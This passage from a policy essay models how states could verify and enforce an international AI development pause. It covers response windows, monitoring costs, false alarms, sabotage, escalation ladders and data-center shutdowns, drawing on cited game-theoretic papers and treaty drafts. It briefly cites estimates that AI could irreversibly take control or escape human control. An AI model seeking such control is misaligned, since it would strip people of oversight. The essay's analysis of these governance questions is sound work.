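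An immediate check is worth 0.12*B* on average, as before. A check that takes four months is worth nothing, because the enforcer would be too late so often that its successes would no longer outweigh its wrongful responses. Responding without the check would be far worse, so the enforcer does best to ignore the alarm if the check takes longer than four months. With a three-month window, the limit is one month.

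A slow check can make a drastic response unusable, but it can also be a reason to make a milder response immediately. With *H* = 0.5*B*, the ratio used earlier for suspending chip exports, responding at once is worth 0.19*B* on average. Waiting is better if the check takes less than about five and a half months; otherwise, the enforcer should suspend exports immediately.

### Setting the limit further from danger

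An agreement can allow more time to respond by setting its red line earlier. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, bases its proposal on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The post proposes limiting AI capabilities so that a skilled team with ample resources would need two to three years to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones.

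The post argues that progress toward a dangerous system will be fastest near the end, because each AI system helps researchers build the next. A violator that starts 80% of the way there would cover the remaining 20% more quickly than the previous 20%. Progress is also hard to predict, so the post argues that aiming for three years and getting one is better than aiming for one year and getting four months.

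The post suggests that governments destroy some of the most capable models they already have, because it puts AI that can fully automate its own improvement only one or two years away. It describes this estimate as a gut instinct and the one-year minimum as somewhat arbitrary. Governments could instead permit a more capable model and allow fewer chips, but they would still have to estimate how far AI is from fully automating its own improvement, which nobody knows how to measure.

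### Threatening to restart development

When two countries have paused AI development, each can threaten to resume if the other violates the pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this threat. A leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in the leader's restart.

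The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. It advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, catching up takes

ln(1 + *u*) / δ months

where *u* is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. With no diffusion, it takes only as long as the lead itself.

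### Would the leader restart or keep waiting?

Gan uses the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

These numbers combine the risk of catastrophe with the value of control. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over AI's strategic benefits at 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances alone takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A country therefore gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance, and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances.

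A leader that discovers a violation in time can restart and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It prefers to restart, so its threat is credible. In general, restarting is credible when

(1 − *p*₂)*Z* > *k* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*Y*

Here *p*₁ is the chance of catastrophe when one country advances, *p*₂ is the chance when both do, *Z* is the value of the control regained by restarting, *k* is the extra cost of development, and *Y* is the value of survival. In the example, restarting regains control worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk, at a cost of 0.8.

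Unlike sabotage, this threat leaves the hidden run alone. The leader hurts the violator by taking away its head start, but doing so also puts both countries back in the race the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### How much monitoring is enough?

A follower that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the leader restarts in time. If *P* is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*P* on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. The condition (*d* − *a*)*L* ≥ *G* gives the same answer with *a* = 0, *L* = 2.2 and *G* = 0.7.

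Gan assumes that monitoring uncovers a violation at a constant average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383, a number he calls the *breakout temptation*. With a 12-month window, the leader needs *m* = 0.032, a rate at which discovering a violation takes 31 months on average.

A follower that did cheat would therefore succeed 68% of the time. The threat deters because the follower would lose so much by failing compared with what it could gain. If the leader has misjudged the follower, and it cares more about control or thinks detection is less likely than the leader assumed, it might cheat anyway and would probably succeed. Holding its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

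Neither country would accept that much monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race. The most monitoring either would accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Even at that level, a violation at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. The countries could therefore agree to enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not enough to make cheating much more likely to fail than to succeed.

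### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The two countries stop improving their AI, but they keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A follower that cheats later starts equally far behind but has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
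|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to uncover a violation would be fast enough at the start. After a year, the same system would uncover a violation more than a month after the follower had caught up.

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so at month 24 each would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the response window falls below 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

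The next table shows when this point comes if monitoring costs change or the leader cannot restart immediately.

| Delay in restarting | Monitoring at half the cost | Original cost | Twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 31.8 | Month 18.9 | Never worthwhile |
| One month | Month 30.6 | Month 14.8 | Never worthwhile |
| Two months | Month 25.4 | Month 10.9 | Never worthwhile |

In the best case, from month 31.8 the pause is too close to its scheduled end for a violation to succeed. At the original cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. A month spent confirming an alarm would count the same as a month spent preparing to restart.

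The agreement could recover some of this time by also requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, which would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that the agreement would then stay worthwhile until month 25.5.

### Could an agreement stop the clock?

Under Plan A, the pause would last five years, well past all of these dates. The plan's supporters have noticed the danger of accumulating chips, which *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares to "dry tinder" that could make AI progress faster and more dangerous once a pause ended. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one remedy. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since it began, for example with kill switches controlled by each country's rival.

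Kill switches would not reach chips that a state had hidden. But the window shrinks in Gan's model only because the follower's research capacity grows. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden project would have only its old chips, and the catch-up time would stop falling even if nobody found those chips.

A hidden project might be dangerous even if it didn't grow. In the example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. Plan A estimates that China might be able to hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, which is not much less. Better protection of the leader's methods would therefore help. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, whereas Plan A's open research would tend to shorten it.

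The window is also shorter between more evenly matched countries. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement would never be worthwhile, though one could begin if that cost were halved. If the countries were equally advanced, either would pull ahead as soon as it cheated, so the window would depend on how large a lead is decisive. An agreement would last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead were 12 months, but it could not begin if six months were enough.

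The example may be too pessimistic about what happens when the window closes, because it treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited for the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower would slow down once it was ahead and had nobody left to learn from. The window is as short as Gan calculates only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

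### When a race is too dangerous to restart

The leader's threat is credible only if the leader would rather race than wait. If the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the leader would no longer prefer racing once the chance of catastrophe in a race rose above 53%.

Some estimates are higher. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that surpasses top experts at nearly all cognitive work. It supposes that at full speed this period would last 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The project stresses that it is highly uncertain and that these numbers are only an example.

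In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. At first, the leader would therefore rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from training in secret. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is then worthwhile only until month 10.4, when the time available to respond has become so short that monitoring is too expensive.

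If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the leader would be willing to restart from the beginning, but the agreement would prevent so little harm that the countries would stop paying for monitoring at month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost would delay this until month 5.3. In these examples, a government that considers a race extremely dangerous has the strongest reason to join a pause but cannot credibly threaten to end it.

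### If the finding might be wrong

Every finding in Gan's model is true, so the leader never has to consider whether the follower is innocent. If findings could be false, then with his payoffs the leader would have to be about 79% sure of a violation before restarting. Restarting against a guilty follower gains the leader 0.4 (1.0 instead of 0.6). Restarting against an innocent one would presumably lead the follower to restart too, so the leader would lose 1.5 (1.0 instead of 2.5). The threshold *H* / (*B* + *H*) is therefore 1.5/1.9.

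With the error rates and the 5% prior used earlier, one alarm is not enough, but two independent alarms are. If the second alarm took two months to arrive, the delay alone would end the agreement at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. An enforcer confident that its threat deters cheating would also have little reason to believe an alarm.

Gan lists false findings among the complications his model omits. The model also covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves out renegotiation and trust-building, which might make cooperation easier. Its monitoring cost includes resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Gan has no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and control, and he presents the dates as consequences of his inputs rather than forecasts. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also developed the underlying model of AI progress.

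Month 18.9 is too dependent on these particular payoffs to plan a treaty around, but the reason the window shrinks does not depend on them. If a state's capacity for secret research grows while its visible AI systems stay the same, its rivals will have less time to respond than its visible progress suggests.

### Could a state retaliate after its rival has won?

In nuclear deterrence, the victim can strike back even after an attack succeeds, for example with missiles from submarines, so deterrence does not depend on acting before then. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the race to build AI as capable as humans offers "no credible threat of a second strike", because the winner would dominate its rival in every field, including the military. If this is right, an enforcer that misses the response window can't fall back on a threat to punish the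 violator later.

In Tan's model, two countries race to deploy such a system. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and brings a prize worth *V*, of which the loser keeps a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both countries *D*. The average results are

- deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so *D* cancels out when a country compares the two. It prefers to deploy first when

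*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Suppose that π = 0.5, *D* = 10, *I* = 1, *V* = 6 and *S* = 0. Deploying first brings −3 on average and letting the rival deploy brings −5, so each country would rush to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the *suicide region*. Here it runs from 2 to 12, and a worse catastrophe would widen it. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that refrains from attacking avoids the war, so the fear of war restrains it.

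These results depend heavily on the assumption that the loser keeps almost nothing. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, a country would rush only for prizes above 4. If the loser kept 40%, the prize would have to exceed 10, and with an equal split neither country would gain by being first. Tan justifies an *S* near zero by arguing that a superintelligent system would speed up progress in every field, but the model does not show how this would happen or how long it would take.

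Total dominance also requires the winner to take away the loser's ability to fight back. Finishing a training run would not by itself destroy the loser's submarines or give the winner missile defenses, so a nuclear-armed loser could probably still retaliate for some time. Suppose a successful winner faced a 25% chance of retaliation that did 20 units of damage. The smallest prize worth rushing for would rise from 2 to 7, so a country that expected a prize of 6 would not rush.

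The loser might not carry out such a threat. If it had lost everything, it would have little reason for restraint, but a winner could offer terms better than nuclear war, and most governments would probably accept them. Retaliating after a rival succeeds is therefore less reliable than acting beforehand, and it might become impossible as the winner put its new system to use. This is a weaker conclusion than Tan's, which is that no such threat exists, but it still supports MAIM's emphasis on sabotaging a project before it succeeds.

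Tan and Gan also disagree about whether the enforcer should join the race. In Tan's model, waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so racing doesn't make a country less safe. In Gan's, a second racer doubles the risk from 20% to 40%, so a leader might refuse to restart. Gan's assumption seems more plausible for a response to a hidden run, because a violator that saw its rival restart would have a reason to hurry, and Tan himself assumes that a system is more likely to be safe if its developers take longer over it.

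An accurate alarm could make that hurry worse. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race in its early stages, since a country that knows its rival is years from success has time to be careful. But if monitoring showed that the rival was about to succeed, the country behind might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. To prevent this, Tan suggests an agreement to share the prize. Such an agreement would be hard to make credible, because a winner that dominated everyone else could refuse to share.

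## Which responses remain credible when errors are counted?

The table compares six ways an enforcer can respond to an alarm besides restarting its own AI development. The entries are rough judgments, because there is no public record of any government responding to a hidden run.

| Response | Effect on a real run | Harm to an innocent state | Speed | Reversible? | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
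| Demand an inspection | None directly, but may expose it | Low | Days to months | Yes, except for secrets that inspectors learn | Low |
| Suspend chip supplies | None if the violator already has its chips | Moderate: delays lawful projects | Quick to order, months to hurt | Yes | Moderate, mostly in trade |
| Impose sanctions | None directly | Moderate to high, across the whole economy | Months | Yes, but slowly | Moderate, mostly in trade |
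| Covert cyber sabotage | A delay, occasionally a stop | Moderate to high, since damage can spread | Days if the attacker already has access, otherwise months | Partly | High if the target traces it |
| Open attack on a data center | Stops work at that site | Very high | Days | No | Very high |
| Shut off new data centers under Plan A | None on chips hidden elsewhere | Low if brief | Hours to days | Yes, unless the enforcer destroys them | High: the other side can do the same |

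Suspending chip supplies affects the next run more than the current one. A violator with 25,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months whatever its suppliers do. One with 10,000 that is waiting for the other 15,000 would need 7.6 months, so a suspension then gives the enforcer about four and a half more months. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back even countries that refuse to join an agreement. The coalition would have less power over China, which makes its own chips and has smuggled in many more.

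Sanctions can hurt a violator without damaging its data center, but the harm depends on how much its economy relies on the enforcer's. They also hurt people who know nothing about the run, as well as the enforcer's own exporters. A three-month run would probably end before sanctions did much damage, so they deter as a punishment rather than as a way to stop the run.

Sabotage could come sooner. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax and say that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. An innocent victim might never learn why its equipment failed. It would then be less likely to retaliate, but it would also have no chance to show that the attacker was wrong.

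Several people have proposed open attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in Time magazine that countries that agree to halt frontier AI should be willing to bomb a data center that breaks the rules. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a report that raises the possibility of American strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in general. But the think tank behind the report, CNAS (2026), also argues that AGI would not automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance, because it would still have to find valuable and affordable uses for the technology. If so, *B* is smaller than MAIM's supporters suppose, and an attack needs stronger evidence of guilt.

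The risk of war limits the use of open attack even when guilt is certain. If the enforcer would lose 50 times as much from a war as it would gain from stopping the run, an attack is not worth making when it has more than a 2% chance of starting a war.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, would rather leave this threat unspoken. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, when the host asked whether to get bombs ready for rogue data centers, Harris replied that "certain things don't have to be said". If the threat is unspoken, a government can back down without embarrassment. It therefore has less to lose by holding back, and a rival has to guess how likely an attack is.

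### When the response itself fails

The earlier calculations assumed that every response works. Suppose instead that it works with probability *s* and otherwise has no effect on anyone. A guilty state then expects to lose *drsL* and an innocent one *arsL*, so the deterrence condition becomes

*rs* ≥ *G* / ((*d* − *a*)*L*)

The right side is 0.4 in the running example. To deter this rival, a response that works 80% of the time must follow at least half of all alarms, and one that works 50% of the time must follow at least 80% of them. A response that works less than 40% of the time can't deter the rival even if it follows every alarm.

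Several things could make *s* low. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and watch its performance closely, so after an attack they can go back to the last good copy. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage disabled 11% of the chips halfway through a 90-day run and the rest kept working, the remaining 45 days of work would take 51. To delay the run by three months, the attack would have to disable two-thirds of the chips.

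A violator can also divide a run among several sites. If an attack on each site succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all three sites of a three-site run is 51%. With five sites it falls to 33%, below the 40% needed. These figures somewhat understate the effect of the attacks, since a run that loses four of its five sites will slow down a great deal even if it continues.

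The analysis so far assumes that a failed attack does not harm the enforcer. In practice, a failed attack may provoke the same retaliation as a successful one. If failing against a guilty state would harm the enforcer as much as succeeding would benefit it, an attack is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to succeed, however strong the evidence of guilt.

An enforcer that correctly identifies a guilty country may still attack the wrong building. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of stopping the run, a 10% chance of destroying a lawful data center instead, and a 10% chance of achieving nothing. If stopping the run has benefit *B*, and destroying the lawful data center does as much harm as attacking an innocent country (*H* = 9*B*), the attack's expected value is 0.8*B* − 0.1 × 9*B*, or −0.1*B*. The enforcer would then do better not to attack, even if it were certain that the hidden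 run existed.

### Mild enough to use, severe enough to matter

A response deters only if it would hurt the violator enough and the enforcer would be willing to use it. But the more a response would hurt the violator, the less willing the enforcer tends to be to use it. The next table shows how often the rival cheats under three invented responses if the enforcer decides after each alarm whether to respond. It uses the inspection-game formula *q*\* = *aH* / (*aH* + *dB*), with *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05 as before.

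| Response | Loss to the target | Cheating if *G* = 20 | Cheating if *G* = 30 | Cheating if *G* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (*H* = 0.1*B*) | 30 | 0.6% | Always | Always |
| Intermediate (*H* = *B*) | 60 | 5.9% | 5.9% | Always |
| Severe (*H* = 9*B*) | 100 | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The enforcer does best with the mildest response that still outweighs the rival's gain. The mild response almost eliminates cheating when *G* = 20, but doesn't deter it at all when *G* = 30, because (*d* − *a*)*L* is only 22.5. The severe response outweighs all three gains, but the enforcer is so reluctant to use it that the rival cheats more than a third of the time.

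An enforcer that doesn't know *G* has reason to err on the side of severity. If *G* is 30, the rival always cheats under the mild response, but the severe one leaves cheating at 36%. The intermediate response would have been much better than either.

The enforcer can also combine mild penalties. Suppose it adds a sanction that costs the target another 30, which doubles the harm of a mistake but brings no extra benefit. The two penalties together would outweigh gains of up to 45, and with *H* = 0.2*B* the rival would cheat only 1.2% of the time. This works only if the target cannot avoid both penalties in the same way, for example by finding a new trading partner.

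The 0.6% figure also makes the mild response look too effective. It assumes that *B* is ten times *H*, but a response that leaves the run going may do the enforcer little good. If a chip suspension did as much harm against an innocent state as good against a real run, *H* would equal *B* and the rival would cheat 5.9% of the time, even with *G* = 20. An inspection demand is more likely to have a low ratio of *H* to *B* because it can lead to further action.

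### A mild response first, a severe one later

An enforcer could impose the mild penalty after one alarm and the severe one only if a second, independent alarm confirms it. A guilty state triggers both alarms 64% of the time and an innocent one 0.25% of the time. If the penalties cost the target 30 and then another 100, the rival complies when

(0.8 − 0.05) × 30 + (0.64 − 0.0025) × 100*r* ≥ 30

where *r* is now the share of confirmed alarms that bring the severe response. This gives *r* = 12%.

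| Policy | How often the rival cheats | How often the severe response must follow when its condition is met | Chance that a state that always complies suffers the severe response at least once in twenty periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild response only | Always | Not used | 0 |
| Severe response after one alarm | 36% | 40% | 33% |
| Severe response after two alarms | 3.4% | 47% | 2% |
| Mild after one alarm, severe after two | 3.4% | 12% | 0.6% |

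The staged policy avoids most of the trade-off. The second alarm causes the entire fall in cheating from 36% to 3.4% because it makes the enforcer much surer of guilt. The mild penalty provides 22.5 of the 30 needed for deterrence, so the enforcer can rely less on the severe one. The drawback is that an innocent state suffers the mild penalty in 5% of periods, an average loss of 1.5.

The result depends on the alarms being independent. If there is a 10% chance that the second system repeats the first, cheating rises from 3.4% to 9%.

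The enforcer can use a refusal to admit inspectors in place of the second alarm. If guilty states always refuse and 5% of innocent ones do, cheating falls to 2.7% even with *H* = 9*B*. If half of innocent states refuse, cheating is 22%. The enforcer therefore has to offer inspections that most innocent governments can accept before it threatens a severe response to refusal.

Baliga and colleagues' warning about weaker weapons still applies, because an enforcer with a mild option may use it and go no further. The mild penalty helps only if the rival believes that at least 12% of confirmed alarms will lead to a harsher response.

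### What the delay costs

The calculation above assumed that the second alarm comes at once. Suppose instead that the response window is three months long, the first alarm is equally likely to come at any point in it, and a late attack leaves the violator no worse off. The enforcer doesn't know when the run began.

| Time to confirm the first alarm | How often the rival cheats |
|---|---|
| No delay | 3.4% |
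| One month | 5.0% |
| Two months | 9.5% |
| More than about 2.6 months | Always |

Waiting two months for confirmation still leads to much less cheating than attacking after the first alarm. But once confirmation takes so long that few attacks would arrive in time, the staged policy works almost the same as the mild response alone.

Early penalties also give a violator time to copy its model or move its chips. This makes a later severe response less effective against a violator but no less harmful to an innocent state, which has nothing to move. If the warning cut an attack's chance of success from 100% to 50%, cheating would rise from 3.4% to 6.6%. The enforcer could avoid this by seeking confirmation quietly, but it would then lose the deterrence that the mild penalty adds.

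### What the MIRI draft does about a suspected violation

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues follows a similar sequence. A government that suspects another of a violation notifies both that government and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too long for AI.

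If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can ask for a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. A country must accept at most 20 such inspections a year, though the Council can change that number.

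When the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says members accept the dispute process to keep unnecessary Protective Actions to a minimum. A government can also complain that somebody has misused these actions. A wrongly accused state therefore has some recourse, though perhaps only after the damage is done.

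Giving up hardware has some advantages of both mild and severe responses. It ends the run if inspectors take the right chips, and they can return the chips if the finding was wrong. But it requires the violator to cooperate, and a government that hid its chips may refuse.

The timetable works better against large runs than small ones. If the accused takes its full five days to explain and the Council approves an inspection immediately, inspectors arrive about six days after the complaint, soon enough to interrupt a three-month run. But 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days, before the explanation was due. A member could save time by requesting an inspection straight away. Even then, searches at the gate would stop a truckload of chips more reliably than a file sent over a cable.

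The draft's greater weakness is that it requires consensus to order an inspection. The United States and China are the Council's first members, so each could block an inspection on its own territory unless the rules exclude the accused from the vote. Even if both members were honest and each had an independent 80% chance of noticing a hidden run, they would agree to inspect in only 64% of cases. Letting either member order an inspection would raise this to 96%. It would also send inspectors to more innocent sites, but a discreet inspection does little harm. It makes much more sense to require consensus for an attack.

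The limit of 20 inspections also requires reasonably good monitoring. If inspectors watched 500 lawful sites in one country and wrongly flagged 5% of them in a year, the 25 false suspicions would use up the whole allowance.

### MAIM's escalation ladder

MAIM also includes an *escalation ladder*, a series of increasingly severe responses. According to MIRI's summary, the ladder Hendrycks and colleagues describe starts with covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and then wider hostilities that threaten more than AI. Escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets an attacker test a milder method if it isn't sure the method will work.

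This last reason for escalating is dangerous when the alarm may be false. Innocent owners would repair a sabotaged data center, as guilty ones would, but an enforcer that sees the repair may conclude that it must strike harder. If the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to carry on, the probability of guilt is still 46% after the first attack, which is lower than the next step requires. The staged policy avoids this mistake because the enforcer escalates only when it has learned something new.

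Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state ignores early warnings, refuses to talk and protects its project against sabotage, its rivals will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an innocent state would be to do the same. If 90% of guilty states and 30% of innocent ones would strengthen their defenses after an attack, seeing a state do so raises the probability of guilt from 46% to 72%. If 60% of innocent states would, the probability rises only to 56%. The higher figure for innocent states seems plausible, since an attack gives any state a reason to improve its security, and laboratories also have to guard against thieves and terrorists. A refusal to negotiate would be better evidence of guilt than stronger defenses.

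### Would anyone carry out the sabotage?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could make MAIM's threats credible. They observe that threats of sabotage can themselves be deterred. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Sabotage is also unlikely to be as reliable as a nuclear strike, because the target can rebuild its data centers or train elsewhere.

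Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparisons with nuclear deterrence judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. The state making a MAIM threat therefore doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike, and the target doesn't need to know who attacked it. This answers part of the objection, but a state that disables a project early still has to fear how its owner will respond.

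Both sides cite the American nuclear threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise red line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly what would bring a nuclear response. If so, this also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because the United States could protect its data centers with an equally vague threat. The least destructive forms of sabotage would probably stay below any nuclear threshold, so MAIM's threats to use them are more credible than its threats of more destructive attacks.

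MIRI's objection to the lower rungs is that they only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises it describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI concedes that the sample is small. But if sabotage can't reliably stop a run, the enforcer must threaten broader punishment to deter it. Broader punishment carries a higher risk of escalation, so raising *L* also raises *H*.

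A further objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, is that a state might as well try a hidden run, because it loses its AI program whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked. This would be right if trying cost nothing. Suppose a hidden run costs 40 and a successful one is worth 70, for a net gain of 30. Ignoring false alarms, a response that stops the run with probability *ds* leaves the violator with an average of 70(1 − *ds*) − 40. The violator therefore loses on average once *ds* exceeds 43%, even if the enforcer imposes no other penalty. If the run cost only 5 and were worth 35, the net gain would still be 30, but *ds* would have to exceed 86%, which is impossible when monitoring detects 80% of runs.

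Stopping runs may therefore be enough to deter expensive projects but not cheap ones. This makes Hendrycks and Khoja's reply fairly strong for now, because frontier projects need hardware that costs billions of dollars. They add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on defenses, leaving less for research. The costs of hardware and defenses will probably both fall as training becomes more efficient.

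Their defense is less convincing when it relies on covert sabotage to send a message. They say early escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but a rival that mistakes the sabotage for faulty equipment, as Iran did with Stuxnet, will not know that it has. An attacker cannot both hide its role to avoid retaliation and reveal it to strengthen its threat.

A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests stealing the model as another option. Theft would narrow the gap between the two countries, so the victim could no longer expect to dominate the thief. But it would not reduce the danger that the system escapes human control, and it would give a second government a copy.

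### Where the red line leaves time for mild responses

Wildeford and Delaney also warn of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a hard-to-miss line at the point where a huge number of AI systems do AI research with no human help. They expect the transition from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. MIRI considers a much faster transition plausible and objects that the proposed line is at the last possible moment to act.

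MIRI would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. This earlier line makes milder responses more useful because it gives sanctions and chip suspensions time to work. A violator that has only gathered chips is also further from its reward, so *G* is smaller, and the mild response in the table was enough when *G* = 20. But an early line would also prohibit many harmless data centers, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

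A threat to withhold chips might also help with a problem that MIRI finds in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect without inspections. The threat to withhold chips avoids much of this circularity because it requires little evidence. In the earlier example, one alarm was enough to suspend exports, while sabotage required two.

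Wildeford and Delaney describe a very different course, which they call risky. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centers and hide its progress. In the formulas above, this would lower *d* and *s* and raise *H* for a Chinese enforcer, so China would find it harder to deter an American project. China would also have less evidence that a lawful American project was harmless.

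### Data centers within the other side's reach

Plan A would put China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each government could quickly shut down the other's new computing capacity without attacking its territory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the aim of the plan's chip tracking as a "trustless" deal, one that neither side could break even if it wanted to. If the tracking fails, the location of the data centers is meant to ensure that a side that breaks the deal risks losing them.

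A temporary shutdown could hurt a guilty state much more than an innocent one. Suppose the enforcer turns off the suspect's foreign data centers after every alarm and turns them back on if an inspection finds nothing. An innocent state loses 5, while a guilty one permanently loses the data centers, a loss of 100. The deterrence condition *dL*₁ − *aL*₀ ≥ *G* becomes 80 − 0.25 ≥ 30, so the threat deters easily. This assumes that inspections reliably clear the innocent and never clear the guilty.

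A shutdown does not stop a hidden run, because the hidden chips are somewhere else. It may even help the hidden run relative to open projects. The AI Futures Project is reassured that a secret project would fall behind much larger open ones, but if both governments shut down each other's new data centers, the open projects would lose much of their computing power and the secret one would lose none.

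A government that gains from weakening its rival would benefit from a shutdown even if the rival had not cheated. *H* would then be negative, and the government might welcome a false alarm or act without one. The rival's ability to respond in kind is supposed to prevent this. If the government gains 20 from a shutdown and would lose 50 if its own foreign data centers were shut down, it has a reason to hold back only if it expects retaliation at least 40% of the time.

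Moving first would be especially attractive if it made retaliation less likely. In a crisis, each government might shut down the other's data centers because it feared the other was about to act. Reversible shutdowns are safer in this respect than explosives or kill switches that ruin the chips, since a government that loses its data centers to a false alarm can still hope to get them back.

Canada and Mongolia would have to agree as well. Shutting down a data center remotely might need only a prior arrangement with the host country, but seizing or bombing one in a third country could start a new dispute. An American ally such as Canada might also be quicker to accept an accusation against China than one against the United States. Letting the host demand evidence before allowing a shutdown would better protect the innocent, but a violator could keep training while the host decided.
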